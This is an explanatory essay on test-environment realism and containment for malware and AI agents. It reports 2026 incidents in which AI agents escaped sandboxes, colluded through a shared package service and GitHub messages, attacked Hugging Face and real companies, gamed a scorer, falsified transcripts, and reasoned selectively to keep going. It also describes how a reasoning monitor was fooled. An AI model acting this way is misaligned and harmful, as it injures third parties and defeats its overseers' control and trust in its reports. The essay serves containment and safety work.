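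The real botnet was also much larger. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Infiltrate Storm Botnet Successor*, researchers at the University of Mannheim saw up to 30,000 Waledac bots an hour during the day, more than ten times as many as the laboratory had. Owners of those computers switched them off or removed the infection, behaviour that Calvet and colleagues considered very hard to simulate. The criminals might also have noticed the attack and changed their software, which a scripted server couldn't do.

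Calvet and colleagues repeated each setting three times and got similar results. Repetition makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't correct an error that every run shares, such as a server of the wrong size. Joining a live criminal network would avoid some of these artificial conditions, but it would raise legal and ethical problems, and researchers couldn't reset the network to repeat the experiment.

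A test network's layout matters as well as its size. *Gotham Testbed* (Sáez-de-Cámara, Flores and colleagues, 2023) reviewed test networks for attacks on Internet-connected devices such as sensors and cameras. Most had fewer than 20 devices, often on a single local network where every device could reach every other. Malware that spreads quickly on such a network might stop spreading in a real organisation, whose networks are separated. The Gotham testbed has 100 simulated devices connected through 30 switches and 10 routers.

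### From puzzles to cyber ranges

Early tests of AI agents' hacking skills had the same flat layout. They mostly used "capture the flag" puzzles like those in Cybench, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. These puzzles are easy to score because a program only has to check the string. Public ones also come with records of how long human contestants took.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained why the institute was moving beyond capture-the-flag puzzles. Most of these puzzles run on Linux, although many company networks rely on Windows. They usually consist of a few software containers that are all visible to one another, so the agent can quickly map the whole network. They contain few false leads and rarely include intrusion detection. Finding the flag also doesn't show that the agent could smuggle data out or cause physical effects.

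A cyber range can include several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues in one place that matter in another. An agent may have to search a long way, find that a route leads nowhere, and go back. Ghanem pointed out that this work is too dull for a hacking contest but reveals a lot about an agent, because an intrusion may well get stuck there. Good ranges are scarce, partly, he thinks, because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges were built to train people, and they steer the player towards one weakness.

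The difference between a puzzle and a range is partly a matter of arithmetic. If an attack has n steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is

p^n.

An agent that succeeded at each of 32 steps 73% of the time would complete all 32 about once in 24,000 attempts. At 96.3% per step it would complete them in 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% in 60%. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large jump in completed attacks, and a high puzzle score is a poor predictor of success in a long attack. These figures aren't forecasts, because real steps are not equally hard and an agent can often retry one that fails.

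### "The Last Ones"

AISI built "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that simulates an attack on a company network from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours and describes the range as a first step towards measuring operations this long.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including the first completed attacks on a second range, "Cooling Tower". The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each result, calculated by the exact method for a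 proportion.

| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap so much that the rise from three completed attacks to six could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates, so a test result may not hold even for the next update of the model tested.

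These intervals describe how often a model would complete the same range again. AISI used only two ranges, so it has only two observations for predicting success on other networks, however many attempts it makes. Malware researchers face the same limit when they run a sample a hundred times on one virtual machine.

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on "vulnerable networks" when it was "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". This leaves open whether the model could get into a company's network from outside, whether it could defeat a well-defended network, and whether it would attack anyone without instructions. Ghanem had said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker was already inside, because there are many ways to get in.

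### What a range leaves out

Real company networks have users, but Ghanem said that AISI's ranges did not at the time test whether an agent could exploit them once inside, for instance by tricking an employee into handing over a password. Leaving users out could make a range harder to attack than a real company's network. It could also make the range easier, because employees can notice an intruder and their everyday work changes the network while the agent is exploring it.

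Active defenders are probably the most important thing missing from test environments. In many ranges nobody responds to an alarm, so being noticed has no consequences for the agent. If the score is a count of completed steps, a noisy intruder can score as well as a quiet one. In a company, the security team might disconnect the first machine that behaved oddly and end the attack there.

Even weak defences could make a large difference over many steps. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its attacks on an undefended 32-step range, and defenders have a chance d of stopping it at each step. Its new success rate is

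0.6 × (1 − d)^32.

The rate falls to about 43% when d is 1%, about 12% when d is 5%, and about 2% when d is 10%. This calculation ignores the possibility that an agent might avoid detection by working more quietly. AISI's results can't show which value of d is realistic, so anyone predicting attacks on a particular company would have to estimate it.

A low success rate against each company isn't necessarily reassuring, because a criminal can try many and needs only one to be badly defended. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one takeover. A result from a test range may therefore overstate the danger to a well-run company and understate what an attacker with many targets could achieve.

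The ranges are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. The Decoder reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment. When a model completes most attempts, testers learn little from another success. Testers could make the range harder and more realistic by adding defenders and ending an attempt when the model is detected.

### A supply-chain attack that nobody requested

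The Last Ones tests what an agent can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, against targets outside the scope of its task (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they rely on, such as another company's software. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for Astra, and the whole attack took place in a simulation.

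The result disproves any claim that Astra would never do this. It also gives a minimum for how often the model tried, since every completed attack began as an attempt. Better defences in the real world might stop more attacks, but they wouldn't necessarily make the model less likely to start them. The rate of attempts would therefore be more useful than the rate of completed attacks to a company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised.

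The models differed by a factor of about 4.6, which is a reason to expect more trouble from Astra in similar situations. The difference may not hold in other situations, because a new task might have no shortcut that Astra is inclined to take, or might have one that Sol takes more often.

The 29.2% figure also doesn't predict how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary use, because that depends on how often real work presents a comparable opportunity. If one task in 10,000 did, and the model behaved as it had in the simulation, a million tasks would lead to about 29 completed attacks. If only one task in ten million did, a million tasks would probably lead to none. The simulation doesn't measure how often such opportunities arise, so a company would have to look for that number in records of real use.

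An agent might also attack more readily if it took the targets for fakes, in which case the simulated rate would be too high for real targets. But agents sometimes mistake real systems for simulated ones, and then the simulated rate could be a fair guide. Testers could learn more by repeating the test with different networks, tasks and levels of monitoring, much as Avllazagaj and colleagues advise running malware on several machines. If the rate stayed near 29%, testers would have better grounds to expect a similar rate outside the simulation.

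## How has containment failed?

AISI's simulated network kept GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks away from real companies. Other experiments have reached outsiders, although the people running them usually had some reason to think this couldn't happen. Some of them misjudged the program and others the boundary around it. In July 2026, AISI deliberately opened a boundary and misjudged what the agents would do with the access.

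### Worms that outran their authors

*The "Worm" Programs* (1982), by John Shoch and Jon Hupp, describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Their worm was a program that ran on several computers at once and added more as needed. They wanted to use machines that would otherwise sit idle at night. One evening they left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning dozens had crashed.

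Shoch and Hupp had assumed that every copy of their worm would behave like the one they had tested, but one copy apparently became corrupted as it moved between machines. Whenever somebody restarted a computer, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could reach them. Shoch and Hupp ended the outbreak with an emergency stop they had prepared, a message that made every running worm quit, but about 100 computers around the building had already crashed.

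Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet on 2 November 1988. According to the appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to protect their machines, so he programmed the worm to install itself after one in seven positive results.

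He underestimated how often the worm would ask. Suppose every computer already has a copy, each copy contacts c computers an hour, and no copy ever quits. The number of copies then grows each hour by a factor of

1 + c/7.

When the Morris worm reached a machine that was already infected, it still added another copy about one time in seven. If each copy made seven such contacts an hour, the number of copies would double every hour. The one-in-seven rule slowed the growth but set no limit, and computers across the United States slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet at the time, but this is little more than a guess.

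Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the instructions arrived too late. Shoch and Hupp's stop message also travelled over the network their worm was using, but that network still worked. Morris ran his trial on other people's computers without their consent, and his only other containment was the limits built into the program.

### OpenAI's warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

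In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and test sets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with the cyber classifiers turned off, in sandboxes with no direct Internet connection.

The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared service, Artifactory, to fetch packages for them. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that this was supposed to reduce direct contact with the outside. The service was designed as a safe exception to the isolation, but agents could use it to leave messages for one another and, by exploiting its flaws, to reach the Internet.

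Signs of both problems appeared in May, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the Internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking for a file that was missing from its task. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the Internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw Internet access that the rules forbade.

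In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents kept Artifactory so busy that it crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken control of it, and they shut it down. They rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs the shared password and blocked the flaws they had found. However, the incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

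The rebuilt service had other flaws. OpenAI says the first new connection to the Internet occurred at 00:06 on 8 July, and agents had a new message board later that day. The responders had also erased the old messages without undoing what the models had learned. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and Internet access existed. OpenAI later examined one of that model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

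On 10 July, an agent found the access credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from access to one worker to control over parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

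Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not investigate their own systems until 19 July, when they received an alert about agents' activity there. A day later they found that the agents had taken the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

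OpenAI's investigation began 11 days after the agents reached the Internet, and 22 days after the alert that had not seemed to require a stop. The decision not to stop on 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was at the time, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like one doing its job. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of the service that stood between them and the Internet, and it put a repaired version of that service back in the same place.

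### What the 1,200 agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited outside investigators on terms that let it redact non-public information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned from six days at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

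OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board began with an agent whose task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not give it the flag. After about seven hours, the agent realized this and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours of that post, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They shared tools, assigned one another work and agreed on rules for pausing a plan. Some agents ruined their chances of completing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

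Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI says that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting it. OpenAI didn't check how they had got the flag, but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that hadn't used the intended flaw.

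ExploitGym's instructions were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other methods would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and treated it as an obstacle to get around. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they tended to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

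The investigators' account of motives is less certain than their counts. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

The agents also compromised the test's records. At least 96 transcripts showed signs that an agent had falsified the record of its own commands. The investigators found only small trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But testers who rely on transcripts to detect cheating can't assume that an agent that controls its sandbox has left the transcript intact.

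OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack when, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### A missing boundary at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the Internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs cyber tests for AI developers.

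Each task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no Internet access. But the machines were connected to it, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither knew about the connection until the review. Claude didn't have to break out of anything, and the prompts set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

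The three incidents involved different models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems. Claude had noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the Internet were real, but concluded that it was simulated.
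- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones.

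In August, Anthropic found another set of runs with Internet access that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident. In that incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after finding that it couldn't abandon its task. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of Internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, all in environments built by Irregular.

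The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the site had already reported breaches at three laboratories with one vendor in common. It concludes that the problem is in the supply chain for AI tests and that the models did not fail independently. A shared vendor can spread one mistake across several developers' tests, but the common set-up cannot explain why, in July's account, one model stopped when it recognised a real company and another did not.

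### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. A closer study found what the company calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when this could cause harm.

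Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output of each action from the original run, without context, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified its surroundings as real for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but hardly ever did so while working on the task.

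The researchers also replayed the run from shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence. When the signs of a real network were clearer, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it had. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have lowered that rate more.

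When the correction was blunter, with a line in the output explicitly identifying the host as live on the public Internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have distinguished between real and simulated targets, but the distinction seems to have changed its behaviour only when it was nearly certain that the target was real.

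Reminding the model which systems were in scope also helped, but only briefly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. This fits the results, but a long transcript full of harmful actions may itself make a replayed model more likely to continue.

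The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped without prompting. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 further actions to have an even chance of doing so. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. The tentative suggestion in July that newer models respond better may therefore have rested partly on luck.

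Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but wrongly inferred that it was part of the exercise. It proceeded much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Even a perfectly accurate description of the network might therefore not have prevented the attack, unless the team had also told the model whose permission it had.

Anthropic examined the models' internal activity for doubts that they had not expressed in writing. It found some hints of these, but considers the evidence weak because its tools can produce false explanations. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks or attempts to hide evidence.

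In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time that was true, so the rate may be different with real targets.

### AISI's open connection

AISI had given its agents access to the Internet, and from 25 to 28 July 2026 some of them acted against real people and organisations. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which covers 122 runs on two cyber challenges. AISI chose to run seven models with Internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

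AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Lagonsin reports that in the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure combines seven models that behaved very differently, so it's a poor estimate for any one of them. Comparing the models is more informative, though how informative depends on how many runs each model had.

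iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI noticed the activity when its security monitoring flagged one of the test system's connections. AISI then stopped the runs, and it says it had contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. The hour measures AISI's response once it knew. The agents had been active since 25 July, and because every attempt failed, the delay apparently did no damage.

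Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes AISI's deliberate access from the accidental access in Anthropic's own tests. The difference matters little to an organisation under attack, but it is important for the testers because AISI knew that nothing in the network separated its agents from outsiders. AISI was relying on the agents to stay within their task and on its monitoring to catch them if they didn't.

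AISI published its findings on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases the same day, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded. AISI says all of its agents' attempts failed, so the successful ones presumably came from the other tester's runs.

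### Causes in common

The four sets of AI incidents differ most in how long they lasted before the testers found out.

| Tests | Assumption that failed | Outside activity began | Testers found out | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Agents could use the package service only for packages | 8 July | 19–20 July | Alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic and Irregular, Opus 4.6 | The environment had no Internet access | January | August | Second review of transcripts |
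| Anthropic and Irregular, three other models | The environment had no Internet access | April, in the earliest case | 24 July | First review of transcripts |
| AISI | Agents with Internet access would keep to their task | 25 July | About 28 July | Security monitoring |

Anthropic's incidents took longest to discover because nobody was watching the network for connections that shouldn't exist. The company acknowledges that it would have helped to check every route to the Internet beforehand or to monitor the runs as they happened. Testers can learn what went wrong from a later review, but by then it is too late to prevent any harm.

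Reviews of past runs can also miss things. Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs overlooked a set of runs with Internet access. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that METR (2026) reports no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests.

OpenAI's tools raised alerts in time, and its staff understood much of what the agents were doing, but each warning reached people who saw only part of the problem. The team that noticed forbidden Internet access in May, the staff on call on 27 June and the responders who rebuilt Artifactory in July all had evidence that the boundary was failing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It has since introduced monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

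That estimate is somewhat uncertain, because monitors of this kind can be misled by the reasoning they read. Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents. It flagged all of them except the one involving Mythos 5, which it classified as harmless because the model had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

In nearly all the cases, something blocked the agent's task. An agent that can't finish its task by the intended route, and keeps trying, will eventually try other routes. The agents that left the first notes at OpenAI couldn't reach files they needed. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, and the internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. AISI's misconfigured cyber task, described earlier, also led an agent to try to get into the testing infrastructure.

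No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that can't solve its task runs longer and has more opportunity to find the board.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the ExploitGym team that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended flaw. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, 71 more than the number no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have produced correct answers to dozens of these tasks by some unintended route. If they have, the scores would have been wrong well before anybody attacked Hugging Face.

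An agent also needs a way to give up. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model took this option within four turns of its target disappearing. This result is encouraging, although it comes from replays of a single run.

Anthropic's incidents happened partly because the prompts never specified which systems Claude could attack. But the agents in ExploitGym knew which flaw they were supposed to use and still put enormous effort into evading the restriction. Stated limits can correct an honest misunderstanding, as they seem to have done in the replays of Opus 4.7, but they are much less reliable when the agent expects to score better by breaking them.

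The shared service made OpenAI's case much worse than the others because it connected every sandbox across tens of thousands of small tests. Agents used it to pass credentials and methods to hundreds of others within hours. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have managed alone. In each of Anthropic's runs, one agent worked alone, so it could not pass on what it discovered.

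### Misconfiguration or model behaviour?

Anthropic says that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is surely right, and it supports The Next Web's view that the problem lies in how developers and vendors set up tests. The search of 481 million transcripts found no comparable incident elsewhere, but this gives the view only limited support because the search began by looking for signs of Internet access. It shows that serious misuse of an open connection was rare across Anthropic's tests, but not that the models would have behaved well if more of the environments had been open.

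AISI's case is the best evidence that containment failures also depend on how the model behaves, because nothing was misconfigured. Seven models ran with Internet access and reduced safeguards, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The replays of Anthropic's incidents also support this. The network was equally real in all of them, but the models behaved differently depending on what they read and how recently someone had reminded them of the rules.

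OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals, but this combination was less rare than the company implies. More than a fifth of ExploitGym's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages since May. OpenAI also found that its products' standard instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. This is strong evidence that behaviour depends on the set-up, although OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

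The two explanations are easier to reconcile as factors in a product:

expected incidents = number of runs × share of runs with a way out × chance that an agent misuses it.

If a team makes 50,000 runs, a faulty setting leaves a way out in 1% of them, and agents misuse it in 2% of those runs, the team should expect ten incidents. Halving either percentage would prevent five of them, and reducing either to zero would prevent them all. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no runs with a way out, whereas AISI's provided one in every run by design, so the number of incidents in AISI's tests depended only on how often the agents misused it.

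The formula understates the danger when agents can communicate, because one agent's discovery gives others a way out. It also treats the way out as existing before the agents start looking, whereas OpenAI's agents created theirs by finding flaws that nobody knew about. If an agent is capable enough, the share of runs with a way out depends partly on the agent.

Testers can measure the first factor more easily than the second. They can check before a run whether a machine can reach the Internet, and a simple check would have caught Irregular's mistake. Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models did not reveal behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, which is roughly what Claude encountered when Irregular's environments turned out to be open.

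## How can a test environment be both realistic and closed?

A test environment has to be realistic only in the ways that affect the result. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a network of decoy computers that caught 66 distinct worms in early 2006. When a worm tried to spread from an infected computer, the researchers redirected it to another computer in the laboratory, so it could spread without putting outsiders at risk.

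A spam bot is harder to study in a closed environment because its instructions come from a criminal's server. An AI agent may need software that nobody thought to install in advance. Test environments therefore need some openings, each of which should be as narrow as the experiment allows. In case something gets through, researchers can also isolate the machine, keep runs separate, control credentials, monitor activity and provide a way to stop a run. Each of these safeguards can also change what the experiment measures.

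### Isolating the machine

Many test environments put untrusted software in a container, which separates it from other programs but shares the kernel of the machine's operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to break out of.

Kreibich and colleagues built GQ, a system for running malware, on the assumption that a sample could corrupt everything inside its virtual machine but couldn't get out of it. Some malware stops working in a virtual machine, so they also kept a set of small physical PCs, which they could restart remotely and restore to a clean state in about six minutes each. Malware on a physical PC has no virtual machine to detect, but containment depends entirely on the network.

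It is less safe to assume that software can't get out of a virtual machine when the software is a capable agent. According to OpenAI, on 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Network controls kept one of them off the Internet until it found a flaw in the package service. AISI increasingly tests whether agents can escape from sandboxes.

### The Inspect toolkit

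AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free software for building test environments for agents. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt it. The toolkit's guidance treats three kinds of isolation separately:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools a model has and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation keeps the model from breaking into the computer that runs the sandbox.
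- Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach, including the Internet.

Controlling an agent's tools, host isolation and network access separately lets testers be strict about one and relaxed about another. An agent solving a puzzle stored in a local file needs a command line but no network. An agent attacking a cyber range needs hacking tools and a network, so testers should strongly isolate the host and give the range no route to the outside. The toolkit offers containers for simple tests, larger groups of containers for complex ones, and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

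Strict tooling isolation can lower an agent's score by denying it something it needs. AISI built its sandboxing toolkit partly because existing sandboxes could run an agent's Python code safely but might not let the agent use files or the Internet.

Malware runs inside the sandbox, but an AI agent's model runs outside it and only the model's commands go in. Inspect, the testing software that passes on those commands, also runs outside. Testers can therefore end a run by sending no more commands and shutting down anything that earlier commands left running. They can also keep a record of the commands where the agent can't alter it, although the agent may still forge the results that come back from the sandbox. AISI is also considering how to defend Inspect against attacks by future agents.

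### Keeping runs apart

Separation between runs stops one agent or malware sample from helping or damaging another, which also keeps the runs statistically independent.

GQ gives each infected machine its own virtual network, and machines can communicate only if the policy allows it. Wiping a machine after each run removes whatever the software left there, but not what it left elsewhere. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents in a separate test, running a different model, found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier runs could affect the later ones without overlapping with them.

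In AISI's July tests, agents communicated through the Internet. According to AISI's incident report, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these instructions. Running agents on separate virtual machines doesn't keep the runs independent if every agent can read and write on the same public website.

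When researchers want to study the interaction between machines, they can let the machines communicate within a closed group, but they should count the whole group as one run. The laboratory version of the Waledac botnet described earlier had thousands of bots, but running a setting three times gave only three independent results.

### A decision for every connection

GQ applies its egress policy to each connection separately. A gateway stands between the infected machines and the Internet. When a machine opens a connection, the gateway queries a separate containment server, which selects from six actions, some of which can be combined.

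| Action | What happens to the connection | Possible use with a spam bot |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It goes through unchanged | Requests for instructions |
| Rate-limit | It goes through at a limited speed | Requests that could become a flood |
| Drop | The gateway blocks it | Attacks that aren't part of the study |
| Redirect | It goes to a different machine | Attempts to infect other computers |
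| Reflect | It goes to a local sink, a server that receives traffic in place of the real target | Spam |
| Rewrite | The containment server changes its content | Instructions that contain a dangerous command |

A separate filter limits how many connections a machine can make, whatever the policy permits. This protects outsiders if the researchers write a bad rule.

Kreibich and colleagues start by allowing nothing out. They run the malware, send all its traffic to a sink, and work out what it was trying to do. They then permit one kind of traffic they understand, as narrowly as possible, and run the malware again. They repeat this until the malware can get its instructions and no other traffic leaves the laboratory.

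Suppose a new spam bot contacts the same web server every few minutes during its first run but sends no mail. The researchers suspect that it is requesting instructions. In the second run, they forward its requests to that server if the requests have the same form as those already seen. The bot receives a list of addresses and starts sending mail, which the gateway reflects to a local mail sink. If the bot later sends a new kind of traffic, that also goes to a sink until somebody understands it.

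Forwarding all web traffic would have been easier, but malware can use the web to attack other sites as well as to get instructions.

The researchers could also limit the bot's bandwidth in case it abuses the permitted connection. If the laboratory's line can carry 10 megabits a second and they allow the bot 100 kilobits a second, it can contribute at most 1% as much traffic to a flood as it could with the full line. They should limit only traffic that leaves the laboratory. A five-kilobyte message contains 40 kilobits, so if the limit also covered mail to the local sink, the bot could deliver at most 2.5 messages a second, and the researchers would be measuring their own limit instead of the bot's normal sending rate.

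The necessary openings can be very small. A GQ activity report lists 682 connections from a Grum-family bot to its command-and-control server and 144,997 attempts to connect to mail servers. The gateway forwarded the command-and-control connections and sent all the mail connections to a sink, so fewer than one connection in 200 reached the Internet.

Strict policies can also reveal behaviour that researchers didn't expect. In 2008, Kreibich and colleagues were running bots that relayed messages for the Storm botnet. They forwarded only the traffic they understood and sent the rest to a sink, although articles at the time often said that these relays did nothing malicious themselves. In June the sink began receiving attempts to transfer files. Somebody was trying to use the bots to insert malicious code into web pages. A looser policy based on those articles would have let the attacks through.

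However, writing such a policy by hand takes time, and the researchers can't reuse one for every sample with the same family name. In February 2010 they came across a sample that sometimes behaved like one family, MegaD, and sometimes like another, Grum. A policy written for either family would have been wrong for it at least some of the time.

### A broader policy for thousands of samples

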